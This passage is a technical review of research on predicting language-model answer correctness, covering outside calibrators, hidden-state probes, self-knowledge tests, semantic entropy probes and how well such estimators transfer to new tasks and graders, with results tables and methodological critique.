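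The outside model also has to interpret the text well. On Kirin's logic task, the hidden states clearly outperformed a classifier that used only word frequencies in the same text (AUROC 0.641), but they did not outperform every stronger text-reading model that Kirin tested.

### Estimators that see only text

Ulmer and colleagues trained their auxiliary calibrator, a small language model called DeBERTaV3, on answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B, an open model. They used about 12,000 answers for each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The table gives AUROCs.

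| Model and dataset | Token probability | Auxiliary calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B, CoQA | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The calibrator ranked answers better than token probability did in all four cases, although it had no access to the models' internals. A version given only the question still did fairly well, so the calibrator had partly learned which kinds of question each model gets wrong. Adding the answer improved the results, and adding the model's written reasoning improved them further.

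The training labels also favour learning about questions rather than individual answers, because all the questions in a cluster of similar ones get the same target, whether or not each was answered correctly. But a cluster could have as few as three questions, so an answer's own grade could change its target by up to a third. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, these labels gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for right-or-wrong labels. On CoQA, the two kinds of label did equally well.

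These scores are for new questions from the training dataset, so they don't measure transfer. Ulmer and colleagues list distribution shift as a limitation. An estimator that has memorised which trivia topics a model is bad at would have little basis for judging the model's answers in algebra.

An outside observer can also use its own hidden states. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024), a target model writes the answers and a tool model reads them. The tool model supplies its hidden activations and features based on entropy and token probability, and a supervised model learns to predict the labels from them. When the tool and the target are different models, the estimator has no access to the target's internal states, so its success can't depend on the target's self-knowledge.

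### Learning from several models' mistakes

*Generalized Correctness Models* trained one estimator on graded answers from eight models. Each training example had a question, the name of the model that answered it, the full answer and a judge model's grade. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 such examples per model. The estimator's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. For comparison, they also trained a separate estimator on each model's examples.

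They first tested whether models have an advantage in predicting their own correctness. A simple comparison of two models can mislead because one may be a better predictor in general, as Mistral was when Kapoor's team had it judge LLaMA-2's answers. One way to correct for this is to compare the two models' average AUROC for predicting their own correctness with their average for predicting each other's. Both averages then include each model once as a predictor and once as a target. The table applies this comparison to the published MMLU results.

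| Pair of models | What the predictor sees | Predicting themselves | Predicting each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and answer | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and answer | 0.783 | 0.797 |

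When given only the question, the models were slightly better at predicting themselves than each other, by 0.005 to 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.013 for Kadavath's two models. When also given the answer, they were slightly better at predicting each other. This may be because a model that answers wrongly out of a false belief still holds that belief when it grades the answer, while another model may not share it. The differences are small and reported without error bars, so some or all could be noise. The researchers concluded that self-prediction has no consistent advantage.

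A comparison without any training gave a similar result. Of five small models, Qwen3-8B best predicted every model's correctness. Its AUROC was 0.819 to 0.844 for the other four models but 0.794 for itself.

### What the general estimator uses

The researchers removed parts of the input to see which ones mattered, training a new estimator each time. The table gives AUROCs for predicting Llama 3.1 8B's correctness on MMLU.

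| Input | Specific estimator | General estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone accounts for about two-thirds of the specific estimator's margin above chance. Knowing which option the model chose adds 0.075, since the estimator can use its own knowledge to judge whether that option is right. The full answer adds another 0.047, which the researchers attribute to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". But the full answers averaged 198 tokens, and many of the mathematics answers included reasoning, so the estimator may also have been detecting mistakes in the reasoning.

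Removing the model's name from the version that was given only the chosen option lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The general estimator therefore seems to work mostly as a grader and to need little information about the particular model it is grading.

The general estimator's lead over the specific estimators also depends on the amount of training. Each estimator made one pass through its data, so the general one trained on eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both types until they began to overfit, the specific estimator for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894 and the general one from 0.890 to 0.912. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, so undertraining accounted for nearly half of the specific estimator's disadvantage.

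### Transfer to new models and a new dataset

The next table shows how the MMLU-trained general estimator did on two models absent from its training data and on TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a model included in that data. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE. The untrained score comes from asking a model whether the answer is correct.

| Test | Untrained | Specific estimator trained on the target | General estimator |
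|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.643, 0.042 | 0.853, 0.026 | 0.876, 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 0.861, 0.074 | 0.876, 0.022 | 0.877, 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.839, 0.155 | 0.895, 0.023 | 0.896, 0.105 |

On each of the two new models, the general estimator ranked answers at least as well as an estimator trained on that model's own record, and for Phi-3-mini it was also better calibrated. This suggests that predicting a model's correctness doesn't require knowledge private to that model.

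The general estimator's ranking transferred almost perfectly to TriviaQA, but its calibration did not. Its AUROC was close to the 0.905 of a general estimator trained on TriviaQA. Its ECE was more than four times that of the specific estimator, but adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

The transfer from MMLU to TriviaQA involves a new format and new topics, but both datasets mostly test knowledge. For example, Qwen3-8B can recognise a wrong capital city in either one. The researchers also report good results on Spider, where models turn questions into database queries, but they trained that estimator on Spider. Those results show that the training method works for code, but not whether an estimator trained on exam answers would transfer to code.

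### Probes that read only the question

The probes in *No Answer Needed* predict whether a model's answer will be correct. They do this before the model answers, when an outside grader would have nothing to check for mistakes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets, including three new ones about which country a city is in, the birth years of notable people and the winners of Olympic medals. The two outside baselines were the assessor and the confidence the model stated when asked. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

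| Test dataset | Stated confidence | Assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cities | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the other factual datasets and the sums, the probe did best on average, though not for every model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, the assessor did better on medals. No method did well on GSM8K.

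Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say the probe's better transfer confirms that the hidden states carry a signal about the model's own competence that the question text lacks. But the probe and the assessor use different classifiers as well as different inputs. The probe only compares two averages, while the assessor fits a separate weight to each of 3,072 numbers. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, averaged 0.86 on TriviaQA but only 0.57 on notable people. Flexible classifiers learned the trivia questions better but transferred worse, so some of the probe's advantage may come from its simplicity.

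An embedding model may also contain less information than a language model about how obscure a fact is. On the birth-year questions, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while its lowest-scoring correct answers included those for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. Another language model would also have been trained on more text about Einstein than about Keith. A fairer control, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not try, would apply the same averaging method to a different language model's hidden states.

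Some of the signal may be more specific to the model. Several models sometimes replied "I don't know", and the probe scored those questions even lower than the ones the models answered incorrectly. The training labels count these replies as wrong, so the probe could have learned to detect that the model is about to decline. Another model's states might predict this poorly, because models differ in how readily they decline. But predicting that a model will decline is easier and less useful than predicting a confident mistake.

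The failure on GSM8K was partly due to the choice of layer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the layer chosen on TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K, and the best layer gave 0.625. Scores on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the researchers used for training. On the other datasets, training on about 2,560 questions was enough to match the results of training on all 48,540.

### Questions that only one model gets right

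When two models find the same questions hard, results on a whole dataset can hide a model's privileged access to whether its own answers are correct. *Masked by Consensus* therefore includes a second set of tests that uses only questions that exactly one of two models answered correctly, as Kadavath's comparison of mean scores did.

A made-up example shows why this helps. A target model and another model each answer 100 questions, 50 that look easy and 50 that look hard.

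| Outcome | Looks easy | Looks hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | 5 |
| Only the target right | 5 | 5 |
| Only the other model right | 5 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 35 |

We can compare three predictors of the target's correctness. The first gives a question 1 point if it looks easy and 0 if it looks hard. The second adds a point to that score when the target's hidden states contain a sign of recall, which appears on 80% of the questions the target gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. The third instead adds a point when the other model's hidden states contain the same sign, which appears at the same rates on the questions that model gets right and wrong. These rates hold for every type of question in the table. The AUROCs are as follows.

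| Predictor | All 100 questions | The 20 where the models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Difficulty and the target's recall | 0.896 | 0.725 |
| Difficulty and the other model's recall | 0.817 | 0.275 |

The difficulty-only predictor does well overall but no better than chance on questions that only one of the two models gets right. Of the ten questions that only the target gets right, five look easy and five look hard, and the same is true of the ten that only the other model gets right. Difficulty therefore can't separate the two groups, but a signal of whether the target recalls the answer can.

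The last row shows that the gap between a model's own probe and another model's can exaggerate how much the model's own states add. The other model's recall helps slightly overall, because the models usually agree. Where they differ, it is misleading, because the other model is right exactly when the target is wrong. The gap between the second and third predictors is 0.45, but the target's recall is only 0.225 better than difficulty alone.

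### A small advantage on factual questions

*Masked by Consensus* used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes read the hidden states at the last token of the question and were trained on all kinds of questions, not only those on which the models differed. If trained only on those, a probe could have predicted the other model's success and reversed the prediction.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. The next table shows the AUROC advantage of the target's own states over the best of the other models' states, averaged over layers. Each cell gives the difference for all questions, then for those on which the models disagreed. Mintaka is another set of factual questions, and HotpotQA was used without its supporting documents. The other models also included a larger one, Qwen 3 32B.

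| Dataset | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.017, 0.023 | 0.002, 0.032 | −0.005, 0.016 |
| TriviaQA | 0.018, 0.034 | 0.000, 0.018 | −0.010, 0.015 |
| HotpotQA | 0.021, 0.025 | −0.012, 0.020 | −0.007, 0.015 |

Across all questions, only Gemma's states predicted their own model's correctness clearly better than other models' states did. Gemma's states were also often the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better. On questions where the models differed, all three models' correctness was better predicted from their own states on every dataset. This advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model retrieving a fact from memory.

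The advantage is small, though, and the probes using the model's own states were not accurate on these questions. The paper also reports each gap as a share of the distance between the outside probe and a perfect score. The AUROCs implied by these figures are between about 0.50 and 0.57 for a model's own states, and at most about 0.59 at the best layer. Some of the outside probes score slightly below 0.50, as they would if the other model's recall were misleading. The results suggest a real but weak private signal, far weaker than the one in the made-up example.

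Much of the remaining signal comes from familiar names and topics. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, then trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for this shortened text. These probes kept about 75% of the original margin above chance on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, but only 54% on Mintaka. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems similar to GSM8K, they fell to chance.

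This could explain much of the pattern in *No Answer Needed*. A trivia-trained probe that relies on familiar names should transfer to questions about cities and people but fail on word problems about savings accounts. Reliance on familiar names doesn't obviously explain the probe's success on simple sums. Familiarity could be either public or private, since famous people are familiar across models, but which obscure people are familiar may vary from model to model.

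### No advantage found on mathematics

On MATH's competition problems, the estimator did no better with a model's own internal states than with another model's, even where the two models differed. The differences in AUROC were between −0.004 and −0.011. The paper's explanation is that a math problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any capable model can detect.

The implied AUROCs were about 0.65 for Gemma and 0.4 for Llama, whichever model's states the probe used. Neither is close to the 0.5 expected from a predictor of shared difficulty. In the made-up example, difficulty could not predict which model would be right because it affected both equally. But if one model does better on hard problems, difficulty or topic can help predict which of the two will be right. A score above 0.5 on questions where the models differ therefore does not establish privileged access, and the comparison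 with another model's states is still necessary.

The probes also had to predict much further ahead in the mathematics test. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens, but could write up to 2,048 tokens of working for a mathematics problem. By the end of the question, a model may have begun to retrieve a fact, but it can't yet have made a mistake in a later step of its solution. Private information about mathematics might appear in the hidden states while the model writes its working, so the result applies only to predictions made before the model starts answering.

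*Masked by Consensus* trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so even the advantage of a model's own states on factual questions may not carry over to other datasets. *No Answer Needed* tested probes on new datasets but did not use another model's hidden states as a control. Researchers could test for transfer with this control by training probes to predict whether one model answers trivia questions correctly, using either its own states or another model's, and comparing the probes on questions from a new dataset that only one of the two models answers correctly.

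## Which features, layers and labels carry over to new tasks

Some probes may fail to transfer because of how researchers built them, even when the tasks share a signal. Researchers choose which hidden states the probe reads, which tokens to include and what the probe learns to predict. Most of the probes so far learned to predict correctness labels. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to the same question would differ in meaning, which requires no reference answers.

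Their measure of this difference is semantic entropy. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the model. A separate entailment model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, put two answers in the same group if each followed from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

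The table shows some possible results when the question is what the capital of Australia is.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten Canberra | 0 |
| Seven Canberra, two Sydney, one Melbourne | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |
| Ten Sydney | 0 |

Kossen's team split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, then trained a linear probe to predict the group from the model's hidden states. The ten samples are needed only for training. After that, the probe can work from a single answer, or even from the question alone.

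One study of four question-answering datasets and five models reports that probes trained to predict a model's uncertainty generalised better than probes trained on correctness labels. The researchers had expected this because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. The uncertainty probes did not perform as well as methods that sample several answers each time, which take five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer. All four datasets involve answering factual questions, so the results are little evidence of how the probes would perform on mathematics or summaries.

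The last row of the table shows the main weakness of semantic entropy as a target. A model that always answers "Sydney" has zero semantic entropy, so a perfect semantic entropy probe would give that answer high confidence. Semantic entropy also doesn't always beat simpler scores. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Stacey and colleagues measured a PRR of 0.51 for semantic entropy and 0.57 for the probability of the answer. A probe that copied semantic entropy exactly would therefore have done slightly worse than answer probability, which needs no training.

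### The same probe under five degrees of shift

Earlier transfer results are hard to compare. In a survey of work on probes, Stacey and colleagues found that no two studies tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets and that nearly half had no strong untrained baseline. Their evaluation, ProbeDrift, covers more than 2,000 probes. Each probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples, so differences in the amount of training data can't explain the results.

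The short-answer test datasets were SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA. The long-answer ones were PubmedQA (questions about biomedical research) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Short answers averaged 2.1 words and long ones 37.5. The table gives PRRs for the SAPLMA design, a small neural network, applied to middle-layer hidden states averaged over the answer. The labels came from AlignScore.

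| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Gemma 2 9B, short | Llama 3.1 8B, long | Gemma 2 9B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
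| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the probe beat sequence probability only for Llama, and only when trained on the test dataset. Stacey's team tested 11 trained methods, and only one beat the baseline on short answers outside the training distribution. Its PRR for Llama in the leave-one-out test was 0.59, against 0.57 for the baseline. The method includes sequence probability as one of its two parts, and its PRR fell to −0.14 when it was trained on a single dataset of the same task.

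Training on summaries worked better for short questions than training on another question-answering dataset, probably because of which dataset was used. For every question-answering test, the single same-task dataset was MedQUAD, a collection of medical questions that generally call for long answers. Trivia questions differ from these in both subject and answer length. The leave-one-out probes were trained on 200 examples from each of nine datasets. For TriviaQA, these included SciQ and CoQA, which are much closer to it than MedQUAD is.

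These figures come from single training runs and may be high by chance. On a smaller set of three test datasets, the Llama probe scored 0.36 in the leave-one-out test and 0.30 after training on several different-task datasets, but the averages over five runs were 0.31 and 0.22. Using four times as many examples raised the scores only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.30 to 0.32.

For long answers, sequence probability is no better than chance, so any probe that beats chance would improve on it. A probe can predict answer quality when it is trained on the same dataset it is tested on, but it mostly loses this ability when it is trained on other datasets. To see why, Stacey and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the two directions that best predicted answer quality in the training data. When they chose the directions using the nine datasets other than PubmedQA, the predictions had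 a rank correlation with quality of 0.62 on those nine datasets and −0.07 on PubmedQA. Directions chosen using PubmedQA's own training set reached 0.35. The hidden states for PubmedQA therefore did contain information about answer quality, but in different directions from the ones learned on the other datasets.

### Middle layers and averaged tokens

The choice of layer makes little difference when an estimator is tested on the task it was trained on, but it matters more on a new task. The next table shows results averaged over six models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

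| Layer | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight before the middle | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Eight after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The last layer is only 0.04 worse than the middle one on the dataset used for training, but 0.15 worse on a different task. A developer who compared layers only on the training dataset could easily pick the last one. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so its hidden states may depend more on wording and format, which change between tasks. However, Qwen 2.5 3B did best eight layers after the middle.

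Kapoor, Damani and Azizian all used last-layer probes in their main transfer tests. Using a middle layer might not have changed their conclusions, since middle-layer probes still did worse than sequence probability on short answers in ProbeDrift.

The choice of tokens has a similar effect. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same three datasets.

| Hidden state | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
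|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random token of the answer | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

On a different task, even a random token from the answer worked better than the last one. The last token may contain a lot of information about how answers end in a particular dataset, which would help on that dataset but mislead the probe on others. The bottom row shows that a probe could predict much of the answer's quality before the model wrote anything, but most of that ability didn't transfer to other datasets.

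Averaging could also dilute the signal when an answer contains a lot of other text. Srey and colleagues asked models to give one sentence of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. The models were no less accurate, but probes generally became worse at detecting their mistakes. Longer reasoning partly reversed this loss. Averaging over only the answer tokens helped some hidden-state probes but made several that used output probabilities much worse, so dilution explains at most part of the loss.

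### Why two studies disagree about linear probes

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes can transfer worse than small neural networks, but Srey and colleagues recommend linear probes because neural networks generally made transfer worse in their tests. The two teams disagree mostly because they fitted the linear probes differently. The table gives Stacey's results for the middle layer, averaged over Llama and Gemma.

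| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution after reducing the dimensions | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps, while the exact solution directly calculates the best weights for the training data. Only the exact solutions transferred clearly worse. Srey's team used gradient descent and stopped training when validation results no longer improved, so their linear probes resemble the ones that did well here.

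A likely reason is that the hidden states have more dimensions than there are training examples, 4,096 for Llama compared with 1,800 examples. An exact solution can then fit every training label, including the mistaken ones, by using directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Gradient descent learns those directions slowly. For a linear probe that starts from zero and minimises squared error, the share of the exact solution it has learned along a direction with variance $\lambda$, after $k$ steps of size $\eta$, is

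$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

After 50 steps with a step size of 0.1, the probe learns 99.5% of the exact solution along a direction with variance 1, but only 5% along one with variance 0.01. Stopping early therefore keeps the broad patterns and leaves out most of the fragile ones. Reducing the dimensions before training has a similar effect, which fits Cho's finding that a probe restricted to five dimensions transferred better.

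Results are mixed on whether neural networks transfer as well as linear probes. In the table, the network transferred about as well as the linear probe trained by gradient descent. Srey's networks did worse than linear probes, but they were trained on only about 800 answers from each dataset, and smaller training sets make overfitting more likely.

### When a different grader changes the answer

Stacey's team repeated part of their work with GPT-5 judging each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The next table shows Llama's results with training and test labels from either AlignScore or GPT-5. Each cell gives the PRR on the same dataset, then in the leave-one-out test, then after training on a different task.

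| Training labels | Test labels | Short answers | PubmedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69, 0.52, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.04, 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.74, 0.61, 0.51 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | 0.66, 0.56, 0.36 | −0.08, −0.11, 0.13 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.86, 0.72, 0.55 | 0.69, 0.31, 0.46 |

On short answers, the choice of grader affects the size of the scores but not the pattern, whereas on PubmedQA it changes the conclusion. When the judge supplied all the labels, a probe trained only on summaries reached 0.46 on PubmedQA's biomedical questions, so the near-total failure on long answers depends partly on grading with AlignScore. This result comes from one dataset, though, and the comparison has no untrained baseline with the same labels.

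The strangest result is in the third row, where a probe trained on the judge's grades for PubmedQA did slightly worse than chance when AlignScore graded the same kind of answers. The two graders must be scoring different qualities. Some of the model's PubmedQA answers were a bare "yes" or "no", while others added an explanation, and the bare answers had low AlignScores. A bare "yes" can be correct, so a probe trained on AlignScore may have learned partly to detect explanations. But separating the two kinds of answer was not enough for good performance, so the probe must also use other information.

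The automatic scores also agreed less with a person's preferences when answers were long. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the scores. On a scale where 0 is no association with that person's preferences and 1 is perfect agreement, AlignScore reached 0.84 on SciQ but 0.32 on XSum summaries. The judge reached 0.80 on SciQ and 0.52 on XSum. With 50 pairs per dataset, the difference between the two graders on summaries could be due to chance.

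Srey and colleagues found a much bigger problem with AlignScore on SciQ, where its labels matched a human's only 60% of the time, compared with 94% for their judge. This doesn't contradict Stacey's 0.84, which measured only how well AlignScore ranked answers and excluded the 81% of SciQ pairs on which the person had no preference. Srey's team converted the scores to right or wrong with a cut-off of 0.5, and a grader can rank answers correctly while scoring many correct ones below 0.5. Training on graded scores avoids the choice of cut-off but doesn't correct the underlying errors.

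### How answer length can imitate a correctness signal

Labels that depend on answer length can make an estimator look better than it is. Srey and colleagues note that *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* studied this effect for trained probes as well as untrained scores. Such labels can also make an estimator seem to fail on a new task when it does transfer.

Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and half of each are correct. The grader, which compares words with a reference answer, marks 20 of the correct long answers wrong because of their extra words.

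| | Labelled right | Labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 50 | 50 |
| Long answers | 30 | 70 |

An estimator that scores short answers higher has an AUROC of 0.60 with these labels, although length is unrelated to correctness. If the grader on a new dataset makes the opposite mistake and marks 20 correct short answers wrong because they leave out details, the same estimator has an AUROC of 0.40. This would look like a correctness signal that reversed on the new task, even though the estimator responds only to length.

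PubmedQA's low scores for bare answers show that this second kind of grading problem can occur. A researcher could test for it by checking how well length alone predicts the labels on both datasets.

### Trusting the probe less on unfamiliar answers

If probes work best near their training data, a system could use them there and rely on token probability elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues tested a simple version of this called Hybrid Back-Off. It measures how far an answer's hidden state is from the average of the training examples, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for hidden states varying more in some directions than others.

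Let $R$ be the answer's position when the training examples are ranked by this distance, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the furthest. The weight on sequence probability is

$$w=\min(R+0.5,\;1)$$

and the probe gets the remaining $1-w$. An answer with $R=0.2$ gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. From $R=0.5$ onwards, the method ignores the probe entirely.

This rule is very cautious. New questions from the training dataset should have values of $R$ spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so the method ignores the probe on about half of them, and the probe's average weight is only 12.5%. The combination still helped. For Llama's short answers, its PRR on familiar data was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. In the leave-one-out test, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability.

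On the three larger shifts, the method scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. It is robust there because it no longer uses the probe. It also can't identify unfamiliar answers that the probe would score accurately. For Gemma, it scored 0.61 in the leave-one-out test, below the 0.64 for sequence probability alone.

The method does worse than the probe on long answers because it falls back on a baseline that doesn't work there. On familiar data, it reduced the PRR from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. It also ranks each score against the whole test set, so a system that receives answers one at a time would need a stored set for comparison. The researchers used SciQ, one of the test datasets, to choose between two versions of the method, but in Llama's leave-one-out test the method also outperformed both of its components on the other two short-answer datasets.

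### Compressed features

Raw hidden states give a probe thousands of numbers, many related to topic or format. Srey and colleagues compared them with smaller summaries in a study of 19 features, training a linear probe for each. Their seven datasets covered short factual answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC).

Internal Variance is a summary with only three numbers. Two describe how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, in direction and in overall spread. The third is the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is high when many next tokens seem possible. The lookback ratio measures how much of each head's attention goes to the question rather than to the answer so far. The table gives average AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on datasets other than the one used for training.

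| Feature | Same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last layer and last token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Average token probability | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Entropy alone | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The raw features were better when the task stayed the same, but Internal Variance was much better when the task changed. It gives a probe only three inputs, which leaves few ways to learn the quirks of a dataset. Its cross-task result was the best of the 19 features, but Srey's team picked it as the best using the same data that gives its score. On Gemma 3 12B, compressed features again tended to lose less performance than raw ones when the task changed, but their ranking changed substantially and no single feature was consistently best.

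The method also partly explains the weak scores at the bottom of the table. A linear probe with a single input can only learn a cut-off and whether high values are good or bad. If it gets the direction wrong, it ranks answers backwards, which is probably why entropy scored below 0.5. An untrained entropy score with a fixed direction would not have had this problem.

The same instability can make transfer look better than it is. One of the two layer measures in Internal Variance averaged an AUROC of only 0.53 across five models on familiar data, but scored 0.72 and 0.66 in the two transfer tests on Qwen3 8B. Srey and colleagues don't interpret this as real improvement, because some probes had learned the wrong direction from their own dataset, while others happened to learn the direction that suited the target.

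The token-probability baseline also differs from the one in ProbeDrift. Srey's team averaged the token probabilities, while Stacey's team multiplied them. For Llama's answers on SciQ, Stacey's team measured a PRR of 0.58 for the product and 0.20 for perplexity, which corrects for length. Internal Variance's large lead over token probability might therefore shrink against the product.

### From short answers to claims in long texts

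Other researchers report better transfer on long texts than ProbeDrift found. According to Stacey and Srey, *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) successfully applied uncertainty heads to texts on new subjects. These heads are small transformers that use a model's attention and token probabilities to score individual claims. Srey and colleagues also cite *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple probes generalised to new subjects and to texts by other models. Both studies trained and tested on claims from long texts, so the format stayed much the same.

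Stacey's team retested the uncertainty heads with one score for each whole answer. On Llama's long answers, the smaller head had a PRR of 0.31 on familiar data and between −0.08 and 0.05 on other data. The transformer itself did not cause this drop, because it transferred nearly as well as the SAPLMA network when the team gave it middle-layer hidden states instead of attention and probabilities. Its leave-one-out PRR was then 0.26, compared with 0.29 for SAPLMA.

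Stacey and colleagues also retested the estimator from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso and colleagues, 2025), another paper that reported positive transfer. The estimator uses a linear probe with LoRA to detect invented entities, such as names. Its 10,000 training examples included some from TriviaQA. In the retest, they treated each answer as a single entity and measured an average PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones.

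These retests show that a developer can't expect an estimator built for single claims to rank whole answers. They don't refute the original claims, because they test the estimators on a different task. An estimator may find the one invented name among a paragraph's many correct statements and still give the paragraph a poor overall score.

Srey and colleagues tested directly whether probes trained on short answers transfer to claims. They had three models write texts on 500 subjects, including people, places and books. One language model split the texts into short factual claims, and another labelled each claim. The team then compared probes trained only on the seven short-answer datasets with probes trained on 256 claims from biographies. The table gives average AUROCs on eight sets of texts that neither kind of probe was trained on.

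| Source of the confidence score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Internal Variance, trained on short answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Internal Variance, trained on biographies | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Last-layer hidden state, trained on short answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
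| Last-layer hidden state, trained on biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Probes trained on short answers kept some ability to detect false claims, and Internal Variance again did better than the last-layer hidden state on Qwen and Llama. But entropy is one of the three numbers in Internal Variance, and by itself, with no training, it worked just as well on Qwen and Llama and slightly better on Gemma, so the training may have added nothing.

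Across all the methods Srey's team tested, the best transferred probe and the best untrained score differed by less than 0.015 on each model, with standard errors of about 0.01. The team describes its best transferred probes as a useful starting point that needs no labels from the new setting, but an untrained score is simpler because it needs no labels at all.

The labels also change in the comparison with biography probes. The grader checked each claim in the training biographies against reference text, but it had no such reference for the other texts. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as correct in the training biographies and 67% in another set of biographies. The two sets differ in people and prompts, but stricter grading of the training biographies probably explains some of the gap, and it may have made the biography probes look worse.

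### Features from another model

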